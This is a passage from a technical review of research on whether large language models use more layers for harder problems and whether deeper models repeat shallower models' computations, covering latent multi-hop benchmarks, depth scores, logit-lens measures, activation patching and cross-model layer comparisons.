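Newer models do considerably better than GPT-4o-era results might suggest. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, and had them answer immediately. GPT-4 got 9.7 percent of two-hop questions and 3.9 percent of three-hop questions right. The table shows results for two newer models, with and without filler (the numbers from 1 to 300, added after the question).

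| Model | 2 hops, no filler | 2 hops, filler | 3 hops, no filler | 3 hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance on four hops. Greenblatt chose question types with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would score below 5 percent, and combined facts that have little to do with each other. Greenblatt also avoided phrases such as "17th US president", which a model may recognise as Andrew Johnson without a separate hop. Users can't turn off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt wrote the start of its response and marked any answer with visible reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that the model sometimes used hidden reasoning, which would inflate its score.

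*ImplicitHop*, from October 2026, covers longer chains in three open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron. It excludes chains in which two non-adjacent entities have a direct link in Wikidata, and chains in which one entity's name contains the name of a later one. Accuracy from memory was 37 to 64 percent at two hops, at most 12 percent at four and 2 to 6 percent at six. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, Kimi answered 99 percent correctly at three hops, 81 percent at four, 58 percent at five and 29 percent at six.

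When models answer from memory, their accuracy falls faster as hops are added than a constant failure rate would produce. A model that scores 64 percent on two-hop questions and keeps 64 percent of its accuracy with each further hop would score $0.64^3$, or 26 percent, at four hops. The faster drop could come from running out of suitable layers or from a lack of training examples for longer chains. Greenblatt's results also suggest that following steps in sequence is itself difficult, since models were better at adding several separately recalled numbers than at following a chain with as many hops.

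But the number of hops doesn't reliably predict what a model can do with a given number of layers. *ImplicitHop* also gave the same three models a random network of 50 to 60 points as a list of connections. They could almost always name a direct neighbour of a given point, but could name a point exactly two steps away only 9 to 40 percent of the time. These models could reliably follow three listed facts, so they could do two dependent lookups. The network question is harder because the model also has to follow several branches and exclude points directly connected to the starting point.

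Accuracy alone therefore can't show that added layers caused the gains from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro. Filler, which adds room for parallel work but no layers, raised Gemini 3 Pro's three-hop score from 18 to 34 percent. Scores also depend on the choice of facts, and Claude Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31 to 52 percent when the questions used better-known ones. Claude Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5, so general progress between models doesn't always improve this skill. Google and Anthropic haven't published the number of layers in these models, so there is no way to check whether the better model is deeper.

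## Whether harder problems use more layers

Researchers can compare a model's internal activity on easy and hard problems to see how many layers it uses, which accuracy doesn't show. If the layers compose intermediate results, longer problems should use more layers, whereas a fixed computation spread over the layers should look much the same on easy and hard problems. The published measurements disagree, partly because they measure different things.

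### The depth score

Csordás and colleagues condense their layer-skipping results into one number. A layer's importance $e_l$ is the effect that skipping it at earlier tokens has on later ones, either on the contributions of higher layers or on the predictions. The depth score is the average layer number, weighted by importance:

$$d = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l \, e_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{L} e_l}$$

In a four-layer model with importances of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the sum of the layer numbers weighted by importance is 1×4 + 2×3 + 3×2 + 4×1 = 20. Dividing by the total importance, 10, gives a depth score of 2.0. If the importances were 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a harder problem, the score would rise to 3.0.

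The researchers computed the score for MATH, a set of mathematics problems graded by difficulty, and for MQuAKE, where the number of hops is known. They used 20 random examples for each level of difficulty or number of hops. The score did not rise with difficulty or number of hops in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B or in the three Qwen 3 models. The researchers conclude that these models use the same amount of computation for every problem, but they leave open how the models solve the harder ones.

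The score could miss some kinds of extra computation. It measures only effects on later tokens, so a final hop that only determines the current token would barely change it. It also measures where the important layers are centred, not how many there are. In a four-layer model, importances of 0, 5, 5 and 0 give a score of 2.5, and so do importances of 2, 3, 3 and 2, although twice as many layers matter in the second case. A model that used additional earlier and later layers on hard problems could therefore keep the same score.

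Solutions to MATH problems are written out in steps, so a harder problem may need more tokens without needing more computation per token. MQuAKE avoids this problem, but language models often fail its three- and four-hop questions when answering from memory. If a model can't connect the facts in one pass, there may be no deeper computation to find.

### Up to which layer each token matters

Csordás and colleagues also traced individual questions through the models using residual erasure. They replaced one token's vector after one layer with an uninformative one, the average vector at that layer over GSM8K examples, and measured the largest change in the probabilities at the answer tokens. Repeating this for every token and layer showed how far up the model the answer still depended on the information in each token's vector.

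Their other method, integrated gradients, divides the credit for an output among the inputs without removing any of them. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. The method moves from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$ and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

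For example, if $F = x_1 x_2$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (3, 4), then $x_1$ and $x_2$ each receive a credit of 6, and the two credits add up to the output of 12. In the language model, the output is the prediction of the answer, and the credit goes to the vectors at each token and layer.

In the Llama models, all tokens of an arithmetic question were about equally important up to the middle layers and mattered little after that. If the models used each number only when a step required it, then in (3 + 4) × 2 the vector at "2" should matter up to a higher layer than the vector at "3", because the multiplication comes after the addition. The result for a two-hop factual question was less clear, but the second half of the layers again showed little sign of useful computation. In Qwen 3, tokens stayed important through more layers, but those needed for later steps did not stay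 important longer than the others.

These tests show how long information has to remain at its original token, which is not necessarily when the model uses it. A model could copy 3, 4 and 2 to the final token by the middle layers, then add and multiply there, one step after the other. Erasing the original "2" in a later layer would then have no effect, even if the multiplication had not yet happened. So the results are better evidence against fetching numbers step by step than against calculating step by step.

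In a fine-tuning experiment, researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic for 10,000 steps, and its later layers seemed to become much more important. In individual examples, though, this change appeared only at the last one or two tokens before the answer, while the other tokens stopped mattering at about the same layer as before. The researchers therefore call the effect superficial. But those last tokens are also where one would expect additional computation, because the model has by then seen the whole question and has to produce the answer.

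### Three measures of effective depth

In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) tried to locate the layer after which a model mainly refines its prediction. They studied Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on three tasks of increasing difficulty: HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24 (problems from a high-school mathematics contest). They also compared each base model with a version trained on long chains of thought written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

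The study defined effective depth in three ways. The first is the layer where the cosine between a layer's contribution and the residual stream changes from negative to positive. The second is the layer where the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the logit-lens prediction from the final prediction falls below half its maximum. The third is the layer where the logit-lens prediction's overlap with the final top five tokens first exceeds 0.3. The table gives effective depth as a fraction of all layers. Each cell lists the values for HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24, in that order.

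| Model | Layers | Cosine | Divergence | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B base | 28 | 0.61, 0.61, 0.61 | 0.75, 0.82, 0.86 | 0.86, 0.86, 0.86 |
| 1.5B long chain of thought | 28 | 0.64, 0.61, 0.64 | 0.75, 0.07, 0.89 | 0.86, 0.86, 0.89 |
| 7B base | 28 | 0.61, 0.43, 0.61 | 0.86, 0.86, 0.86 | 0.89, 0.89, 0.89 |
| 7B long chain of thought | 28 | 0.61, 0.61, 0.61 | 0.89, 0.89, 0.89 | 0.93, 0.93, 0.89 |
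| 14B base | 48 | 0.58, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.85, 0.85, 0.90 | 0.96, 0.96, 0.96 |
| 14B long chain of thought | 48 | 0.56, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.85, 0.83, 0.88 | 0.94, 0.94, 0.94 |
| 32B base | 64 | 0.69, 0.73, 0.73 | 0.95, 0.91, 0.94 | 0.97, 0.94, 0.95 |
| 32B long chain of thought | 64 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.73 | 0.92, 0.88, 0.91 | 0.97, 0.92, 0.92 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that effective depth stays a roughly constant share of the layers as models grow, and that neither training on long chains of thought nor harder tasks increase it. In their view, reasoning models do better because they reason over more tokens, not because they compute more deeply at each one.

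But the measures give different estimates of how many layers do refinement. In the 32B base model, it is 17 to 20 of the 64 layers by the cosine, 3 to 6 by the divergence and 2 to 4 by the overlap. The logit-lens thresholds also aren't strict. An overlap of 0.3 means that on average only one or two of the top five tokens match the final ones. The models don't reach even that until at least 86 percent of the way through their layers, so it is hard to conclude from this measure that they underuse their depth. The late values could also mean that the model holds the answer earlier in a form that the logit lens can't read.

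Some entries are unstable. The 1.5B long chain-of-thought model has an effective depth of 0.07 (two of 28 layers) on GSM8K by the divergence measure, but 0.75 and 0.89 on the other tasks. The 7B base model has an effective depth of only 0.43 on GSM8K by the cosine measure. A threshold rule can produce values like these when a curve dips briefly and recovers. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable, especially those based on the logit lens.

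The comparison between tasks is also less uniform than their conclusion suggests. They tested twelve models, including four tuned to follow instructions. Effective depth by the cosine measure was higher on AIME24 than on HellaSwag in seven models and lower in none, with a largest difference of four layers. AIME24 showed no consistent increase over GSM8K, which is also mathematical but much easier, so the small rise over HellaSwag may come from the kind of text rather than the difficulty. The overlap measure was, if anything, lower on AIME24 than on HellaSwag, with a decrease in four models and an increase in only one.

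### Family stories with one-token answers

Curth and colleagues tried to control difficulty more tightly. They generated short stories that state family relations one by one, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth." Each story ends with an unfinished sentence, here "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", which the model has to complete with the relation. The stories had 2 to 10 hops, with 100 test stories for each number of hops. Every answer was a single token, so the model could not write down intermediate steps.

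They tested models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen 2 and 2.5, and Llama 3 families, with up to 14 billion parameters. They used the logit lens to read the prediction at the final token after each layer. In all the models, words for family relations became highly probable about two thirds of the way through the layers. In most of the smaller models, accuracy then began to rise at the same layer for easy and hard stories. But these models did poorly overall, so they may not have been working through the longer chains.

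In four larger models, however (Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B), accuracy began to rise several layers earlier on easier stories than on harder ones. This would happen if longer chains took more layers. But it could also happen without extra steps if a model is less certain about harder stories, because the right answer may then overtake other tokens in the logit lens only at a later layer.

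In almost all the models, the last layers lowered the total probability of family words, so they did more than sharpen the answer. Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50 percent accuracy on 10-hop stories in its middle layers but only 10 percent at the end. Its final answers therefore understate what it had computed. Its top token at the end was often a fill-in-the-blank line, and Curth and colleagues suspect that this model needed a different prompt format.

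They also used activation patching to track when information moves between tokens. They changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", and measured how far patching in a single vector from the original run brought back the original answer. If $D$ is the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one, the recovery is

$$R = \max\left(0, \; \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{changed}}}{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{changed}}}\right)$$

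For example, if $D$ is 4 in the original run, −2 in the changed run and 1 after patching, the recovery is 3/6, or 0.5. High recovery at the changed word means that its information hasn't yet moved to other tokens, while high recovery at the final token means that the information has arrived there.

In longer stories, information generally left the changed word at an earlier layer. In the main experiment, it also reached the final token earlier on average, which would leave more layers for working out the answer. But it did not arrive earlier when the researchers repeated the test on stories with a wider range of relations.

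The repeat matters because the main patching stories contained only brothers and sisters before the change. A brother's sister's brother is still a brother, so a ten-hop chain of siblings is barely harder than a two-hop one. After the change, the right answer was always "uncle" or "aunt", and a model could find it by noticing the one relation that wasn't between siblings. The number of hops in these stories therefore measures length more than it measures dependent steps.

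Even a model that composes might show only small differences on this task. The links are in the prompt, and a combined family relation is usually a single word such as "grandson", so a model could use the doubling method. Nothing shows that these models do this, but if they did, two hops would take one round, five hops would take three, and ten hops would take only four.

### Fine-tuning on the stories

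Curth and colleagues then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, using only the error on the answer token. They updated all the weights in one version and used LoRA on only the attention steps in the other. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them. They replaced names with labels such as "Person3" so that the models couldn't memorise particular families.

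| | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| New stories of 2 to 10 hops | Solved | Solved |
| Stories of 11 to 15 hops | No loss of accuracy | Accuracy falls |
| Layer at which answers become readable | About the same for all lengths | Later for longer stories |
| Layers that move information between tokens | More for longer stories | More for longer stories, and many more overall |
| GPT-2 XL's perplexity on ordinary text (14.2 before training) | 14.5 | Over 1,000 |

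Fully fine-tuned models give the clearest evidence that a transformer can use more layers for harder problems. On longer stories, these models started mixing information earlier and finished later, a pattern the depth score could miss. They also passed information about early relations through later family words, so they seem to have begun combining relations before reaching the question. However, they lost their ability to model ordinary text. Curth and colleagues suggest that a general language model may need some layers for other jobs, such as joining word fragments, and so has fewer left for longer chains.

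The models that used depth more adaptively did not do better on longer stories. Only the LoRA models, whose answers became readable at about the same layer for every length, coped with 11 to 15 hops. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully fine-tuned models had already used all their depth on the lengths in training, leaving none for longer stories. Another possible reason is that updating every weight over 20 passes through 1,000 stories fitted the models too closely to those lengths. The longest stories also contained more sibling relations and possibly other shortcuts, so the LoRA models' success doesn't prove that they could carry out 15 dependent steps.

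### Why the results differ

Curth and colleagues argue that Hu and colleagues defined difficulty too loosely and averaged over too many tokens to see an effect. Both points seem fair. HellaSwag and AIME24 differ in much more than difficulty, and if one token in a 100-token solution used ten extra layers, the average would rise by only 0.1 layers. The criticisms apply less to the depth score. MQuAKE questions have a known number of hops, and Csordás and colleagues take the largest effect over tokens and examples, so easy tokens can't dilute it. But a maximum over 20 examples can depend on a single unusual token, which makes small differences between difficulty levels hard to detect.

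The result probably also depends on the measure. Curth and colleagues measured the size and cosine of each layer's contribution on their own stories and found only small, inconsistent differences between short and long chains in the pretrained models. Yet some of these models had shown a clear difference with the logit lens. If the cosine measure shows no clear difference, that is therefore weak evidence that a model processes all problems alike.

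The study's evidence also has limits. With 100 stories per level, an accuracy of 50 percent has a standard error of five percentage points, and the patching experiments used at most 30 stories per setting. The study tested one artificial task with all the facts in the prompt, and its largest model has 40 layers, half as many as Llama 3.1 70B. The results are good evidence that some pretrained models vary their use of depth a little, but they don't show how much this happens in larger models on ordinary problems.

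Some evidence also suggests that no single sequence of layers is best for every input. Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, rearranged the layers of pretrained models separately for each test example, skipping some and repeating others, without retraining. They found arrangements that did better than the original model, some with fewer layers. This doesn't show that a model adapts by itself in an ordinary forward pass, since the adaptation came from outside the model.

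### Words that settle late

Differences between tokens in the same text are much larger than the differences Hu and colleagues measured between tasks. Using the tuned lens, Gupta and colleagues followed three-token answers to factual questions in the 32-layer Pythia-6.9B. The first token became the top prediction at about layer 27 on average, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Once "New York" is in the text, "City" is easy to predict, so it can become the top prediction at an earlier layer.

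Harder text can therefore seem to use more layers only because it contains a different mix of tokens. Suppose function words settle at layer 5 and nouns and verbs at layer 20, as they roughly do in this model. The average is layer 12.5 for an easy text in which half the words are nouns and verbs, and layer 14 for a harder text in which 60 percent are, even though each type of word settles at the same layer in both. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026) identifies this kind of bias in comparisons between collections of text and recommends reporting results separately for each type of token.

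It helps to compare words that the model ends up finding equally hard to predict. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, did this with ten GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models. Their measure starts from a word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. If $s_i$ is the surprisal that the tuned lens gives after layer $i$, the word's resolution depth is

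$$D = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{L} v_i \, |s_i - s_{i-1}|}{\sum_{i=1}^{L} |s_i - s_{i-1}|}, \qquad v_i = \frac{i - \frac{1}{2}}{L}$$

Resolution depth is a weighted average, like the depth score, but its weights are the changes in the prediction of one word. Words with the same final surprisal had different resolution depths, so resolution depth doesn't just reflect the model's final uncertainty. People also read late-resolving words, and the words after them, slightly more slowly.

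The link between resolution depth and human reading time is small and varies across datasets. Over eight reading datasets, resolution depth improved predictions of reading time by about a third as much as the model's uncertainty before the word did. The gain came mainly from two datasets, and when the researchers treated the eight as a sample of possible datasets, they could not distinguish the average gain from zero. Still, reading time provides a measure of each word's difficulty that doesn't come from the model.

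Different summaries of the same data can give very different estimates of effective depth. The median resolution depth ranged from 0.38 to 0.50 across models, which puts most of the change around the middle layers. But Riccio and Maturo also looked for the point where 90 percent of a word's total change was complete, and for 60 to 89 percent of words, that point lay in the top fifth of the layers.

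### Reasoning models

In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to models that write long chains of thought. They used a form of the logit lens to read the prediction after each layer, and recorded the first layer at which it came close to the model's final prediction. They called a token a deep-thinking token if this happened only in roughly the last 15 percent of the layers. In an example from GPT-OSS-120B, predictions of common words such as "and" settled in early layers, while predictions of results that followed an operator such as "+" or "=" settled in late ones.

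Researchers tested eight model settings on four sets of difficult mathematics and science questions. Responses with a larger share of deep-thinking tokens tended to be correct more often, with an average correlation of 0.69. Each correlation comes from only five points, because the researchers sorted responses into five groups and compared the groups' average accuracy. The result also depends on the distance measure. For GPT-OSS-120B on the 2025 AIME contest, the correlation was 0.87 with the researchers' chosen measure but −0.70 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

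Even if the correlation holds, it doesn't show that harder problems use more layers. If the groups mix responses to different questions, as the description suggests, the most accurate groups probably contain more easy questions. A higher share of late-settling tokens would then be associated with easier problems.

Response length also complicates the comparison. In one pair of responses to the same question, 19.0 percent of the correct response's 3,725 tokens were deep-thinking, or about 710, compared with 13.9 percent of the wrong response's 27,724 tokens, or about 3,850. The wrong response therefore had a lower share of deep-thinking tokens but more of them in total. Length can't be the whole explanation, however. When Chen and colleagues measured the share in only the first 50 tokens of each response and kept the half of the responses with the highest shares, a majority vote among these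 did at least as well as a vote among all 48.

GPT-OSS also has low, medium and high reasoning levels, which use the same weights with different instructions. At higher levels, the model was more accurate but had a smaller share of deep-thinking tokens. The researchers suggest that the model spreads its work over more tokens and needs less depth for each. This fits the view of Hu and colleagues that reasoning models gain mainly from longer text.

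*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (Meng, Xie and Chen, 2026) seems to contradict that view. The paper uses the logit lens to measure entropy at each layer, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it favours a few. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 28-layer base model, entropy fell below 2.5 by layer 10. After reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, it stayed above 5 until somewhere between layers 15 and 20. Within a single base model, entropy also stayed high for slightly more layers in correct solutions than in wrong ones, but this difference predicted correctness only a little better than chance.

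Hu and colleagues started from the same base model and found that training on long chains of thought moved effective depth only from layer 23 to layer 24, by their divergence measure. Different training methods may explain part of the contrast, but the measures differ too. A readout with low entropy is confident, but it may not match the final prediction. The base model's readout could be confident about the wrong tokens at layer 10 and still be far from the final prediction until layer 23. In that case, reinforcement learning could remove the early confidence without adding steps to the computation. It could also change how well the logit lens works on the middle layers, as full fine-tuning did in the family-story experiments.

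## Whether a deeper model repeats a shallower model's computation

Most of the evidence so far comes from studying single models. Csordás and colleagues tested the question more directly by running Qwen 2.5 1.5B (28 layers) and Qwen 2.5 14B (48 layers) on the same text and checking whether the deeper model computes anything the shallower one does not.

### Predicting one model from another

For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the large model's residual stream at layer $l$ from the small model's at layer $m$. This took 1,344 maps and 80 GPU-days. The relative error of each map is

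$$\epsilon_{lm} = \frac{\|h_l^{14B} - f_{lm}(h_m^{1.5B})\|}{\|h_l^{14B}\|}$$

where $f_{lm}$ is the map. An error of 0 is a perfect prediction, and an error of 1 is no better than predicting a vector of zeros.

If the large model used its 20 extra layers for new computation, its early layers should match the small model's layers with the same number, and about 20 of its layers should be hard to predict from any layer of the small model. If it spread the same computation over more layers, its layer 24 should match the small model's layer 14, since both are halfway up. Csordás and colleagues found that the best matches were clearly at equal relative depths, though some ranges of layers were easier to predict than others. They conclude that the large model is more likely a stretched version of the small one than one that does entirely new computations.

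It is hard to tell how good these best matches are, because the paper shows the errors only as colours in a heat map, without numbers or a baseline. Even a low error could be misleading, because a transformer's vectors tend to point in similar directions. Suppose every vector has a part of length 10 that is the same for all tokens, and a part of length 2 at right angles to it that depends on the token. A map that always outputs the shared part has a relative error of only about 0.2, although it predicts none of the part that depends on the token.

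The models also differ in width. The small model's vectors have 1,536 numbers and the large model's have 5,120, so a linear map's predictions can vary in at most 1,536 independent directions. A high error could mean that the large model computes something new, or just that it represents more features. The difference in width doesn't explain the diagonal, though, since it limits all the maps equally.

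### Why different computations can produce a diagonal

Both models start from the same token and have the same next token to predict. Suppose one coordinate of each model's residual stream starts at a value $x$, set by the current token, and ends at a value $y$, set by the prediction, and equals $(1-s)x + sy$ a fraction $s$ of the way up. A quarter of the way up, the coordinate is $0.75x + 0.25y$ in both models. Halfway up the small model, it contains too much of $y$ to match the large model's value at a quarter. The best match is therefore at equal relative depth, even if the models compute the prediction differently, with one getting from "Imagine" to Yoko Ono through Lennon and the other using a direct association between "Imagine" and "Yoko".

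Averaging over tokens can also hide new computation that happens at only a few of them. Several controls could help separate these explanations. Comparing models of different depths but equal width and training data would keep width from affecting the result. Comparing two models of the same depth, trained from different random starting weights, would show how much error to expect when depth plays no role. Comparing untrained models would show how much similarity comes from the architecture and the shared input. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) used 50 random image networks for this purpose. Such a baseline matters because limited samples alone can raise the similarity scores of wider models, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows.

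Another useful control would be to predict what each layer adds to the stream instead of the whole stream. The stream after layer 24 contains most of what was there after layer 23, so a map can predict it well while missing everything layer 24 added. The comparison should also include problems that only the deeper model can solve, because any new computation is most likely to appear there.

### The same pattern in other models

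The diagonal also appears in models other than the two Qwen models. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 models from five developers, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They ran 2,048 web texts through each model and, at every layer, found each text's ten nearest neighbours, the texts with the most similar vectors. This method compares neighbours instead of coordinates, so it doesn't need a map from a narrow stream to a wide one.

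For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B shared seven of their ten neighbours. Layer 30 of the Llama model had none of the neighbours that layer 10 had, but it shared six of its ten with layer 40 of the Gemma model. In every pair of models, layers at similar relative depths shared more neighbours than other layers did. This is good evidence that models pass through a similar series of representations, at least on web text. The pattern was different on some other kinds of text.

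The stretching was uneven when the models differed greatly in depth. Between Mistral 7B, with 32 layers, and Llama 3.1 70B, with 80, the early layers matched almost one to one, as they should if the deeper model adds new steps later. But many of Llama's middle layers corresponded to a few in Mistral, so the extra layers were not simply a new section with no counterpart. Wolfram and Schein suggest that every model needs a similar number of layers to parse its input, while smaller models can do the more abstract work in the middle with fewer layers.

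Layers with similar representations don't necessarily do the same work, even within one model. Kim and Lim removed pairs of neighbouring layers from Amber-7B. Removing the pair with the most similar representations raised perplexity from 11.0 to 55.7, while removing the least similar pair raised it only to 26.9. In the Pythia models, however, removing similar layers generally did less damage, so similarity is some evidence of redundancy.

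### Stretching a computation with known steps

A computation that a deeper model spreads over more layers can be compositional. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (*A theory of platonic representations in language models*, 2026) trained transformers on artificial languages for which the best possible prediction method is known. Their grammar builds sentences in four levels, much as phrases combine into clauses. The prediction method takes seven steps, each depending on the one before. The first three infer larger and larger units from the words so far, and the last four work back down to the next word.

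The researchers trained models of different depths on the same data and measured how similarly each layer represented translations of the same sentence. The similarity peaked in the middle layers, as the seven-step method predicts, and this pattern stretched over more layers in deeper models. A model still needed a minimum depth to predict well. In their eight-layer models, the researchers used linear maps to predict the results of each step from each layer. They compared the errors with those from predicting one step of the method from another, a kind of baseline that the Qwen comparison lacks. The two sets of errors followed similar patterns.

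These models apparently carry out a chain of dependent steps and still spread it over more layers when they are deeper. The grammar requires no further computation, so extra layers can't add useful steps. The diagonal in Qwen therefore doesn't show that either model fails to compose. Both could be composing the same few steps, with the larger model using more layers for each. However, the evidence for this spreading in the artificial languages is mostly the shape of one similarity curve, so it doesn't show which layers of the deeper models carry out each step.

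### Starting in one model and finishing in another

A causal test is to take a vector from the middle of one model, map it into another model, and let that model's remaining layers finish the prediction. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) did this with three pairs of models in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They fixed a layer of the smaller model and chose the layer of the larger model whose vectors correlated best with that layer's vectors. They then trained linear maps in both directions, with a penalty to make the two maps undo each other.

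The table gives the loss on web text. In the last column, the larger model's vector is mapped into the smaller model's space and straight back before the larger model continues.

| Smaller and larger model | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Starts in smaller, finishes in larger | Starts in larger, finishes in smaller | Larger, with round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
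| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

In the GPT-2 pair, the larger model can continue from the smaller model's vector, translated by a linear map, about as well as the smaller model itself does. The two models' middle layers therefore hold much of the same information. But the larger model's remaining layers don't recover its usual advantage, so either the smaller model's vector lacks something that the larger model normally computes in its early layers, or a linear map can't extract it.

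Lack of width is probably not the main reason in this pair. Converting the larger model's 1,024 numbers to 768 and back raises the loss by only 0.04, so the information survives in the narrower space. But the smaller model can't make full use of it, since its loss is 3.35 when it continues from there. The results are worse for Gemma, where starting in the smaller model and finishing in the larger one gives a higher loss than either model has alone.

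The best-matching layers were also not always at equal relative depths. The vector after layer 3 of 6 in Pythia 70M correlated best with the vector after layer 4 of 12 in Pythia 160M, so the two were closer in layer number than in relative depth. In the Gemma pair, the best-matching layers were at close to the same relative depth. Even a perfect result would only show that two vectors are interchangeable at one point, not that the models computed them the same way.

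Letting the second model run its remaining layers is important. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, mapped vectors from Qwen 2.5 7B into Llama 3 8B but applied Llama's final output step immediately, as the logit lens does. The combination answered 70 of 100 exam questions correctly with vectors from the last layer, but none with vectors from a quarter, half or three quarters of the way up. The failures don't show that the middle layers differ, because the logit lens can also fail on a model's own middle vectors.

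### How far each layer turns the stream

Liu and colleagues, who compared the three accounts of depth, looked for signs of stretching without mapping one model into another. They ran about two million tokens of web text through Pythia models of different sizes and measured the angle between the residual stream before and after each layer.

The first and last layers turned the stream by large angles, close to 90 degrees in Pythia 410M. The middle layers turned it much less, and the average angle per layer was roughly inversely proportional to the model's number of layers. By this rule, a middle layer in a 32-layer model turns the stream about three quarters as far as one in a 24-layer model.

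The researchers also compared each token's series of angles in Pythia 410M with two ideal patterns, one with a turn of about 26 degrees at every middle layer and one in which the turning stops early. About 99.6 percent of tokens clustered near the even pattern. The rest were near the early-stopping pattern, and the ones they checked were the first tokens of documents, where there is no earlier text for the model to use.

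These results count against the idea that each added layer supplies a new level of abstraction. If a deeper model kept the shallower model's layers and added new levels above them, the shared layers should rotate the residual stream by about the same angle in both models. Instead, the deeper model's middle layers all rotate it less. New levels might also add more large rotations, but these still occur only near the start and end of the model. Simple tokens should also stop changing early if later layers add only higher levels of abstraction, but hardly any tokens do.

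The angles shrink faster than the stream's growth alone would explain. If the contributions were equal and at right angles, as in the earlier toy case, the average angle would fall roughly as $2/\sqrt{L}$, so doubling the depth would reduce it by 29 percent. The measured trend implies a reduction of about half. Width could still play a part, because Pythia models differ in both width and depth. Comparing the 410M and 1.4B models, which both have 24 layers, would help separate the two effects.

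Liu and colleagues also measured the angle between the contributions of neighbouring layers. In Pythia, these contributions were only weakly correlated, whereas on a smooth path they would point in similar directions. They don't consider this result definitive because they had no reference for how strong the correlation should be, so they used small artificial models to get one.

Weak correlation also fits both averaging and groups of layers that perform different steps. If all layers estimate the same transformation, their contributions should share a common part. If that part were as long as each layer's independent error, neighbouring contributions would be 60 degrees apart, so under averaging an angle near 90 degrees requires errors much larger than the common part. Layers that perform different steps could also produce an angle near 90 degrees, by writing in unrelated directions.

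An experiment by Liu and colleagues provides some causal evidence for such groups. They gave Pythia 12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", disrupted the vectors for "The Space Needle", and restored one internal vector at a time to see which brought back "Seattle". The vectors that did so were mainly in two groups of layers. The earlier group seems to retrieve information about the Space Needle, and the later group seems to use it to find the city. Repeating the experiment in models of different depths would show whether these groups widen or new ones appear.

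### Two models of equal width

Pythia 1B and 1.4B allow a better comparison, because both have vectors of 2,048 numbers but one has 16 layers and the other 24. Kim and Lim extended their test of pairs of layers to groups of up to six neighbours. For three layers, the joint part, which appears only when all of them act, is

$$U_{123} = F_{123} - F_{12} - F_{13} - F_{23} + F_1 + F_2 + F_3 - F_0$$

where $F_{12}$, for example, is the stream after running only layers 1 and 2, and $F_0$ is the stream before any of them. The subtraction removes everything that single layers and pairs can explain. The researchers then deleted the joint part from the stream, let the remaining layers run, and compared the damage with that from deleting a random vector of the same length.

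The table gives the size of the joint part relative to the last layer's contribution, and the factor by which each deletion multiplied perplexity. The factors for random vectors are in brackets.

| Layers in the group | Size, 16-layer model | Size, 24-layer model | Perplexity factor, 16-layer model | Perplexity factor, 24-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 14.5 (2.1) | 10.8 (2.3) |
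| 3 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 5.7 (3.3) | 52.5 (3.1) |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 2.9 (1.9) | 12.5 (4.3) |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 7.2 (3.2) | 35.1 (2.5) |
| 6 | 1.38 | 1.23 | 52.9 (11.9) | 224 (19.8) |

The joint parts are smaller in the deeper model, which fits the idea that its layers take smaller steps. But deleting groups of three or more layers multiplied perplexity by four to nine times as much in the deeper model as in the shallower one. This is hard to reconcile with layers that merely make independent estimates. As with pairs of layers, though, interaction alone doesn't prove composition. The factors also vary erratically with group size, and the comparison covers only one pair of models.

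Other comparisons at equal width report only the loss, with mixed results. In *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026), increasing a standard transformer from 10 to 19 layers at a width of 768 lowered the loss from 3.064 to 2.941. In *The Depth Delusion* (2026), a 24-layer model with a width of 512 had a higher loss than a 16-layer model of the same width. Even when extra layers lower the loss, the loss doesn't show whether the deeper model performs new steps or finer versions of the shallower model's steps.

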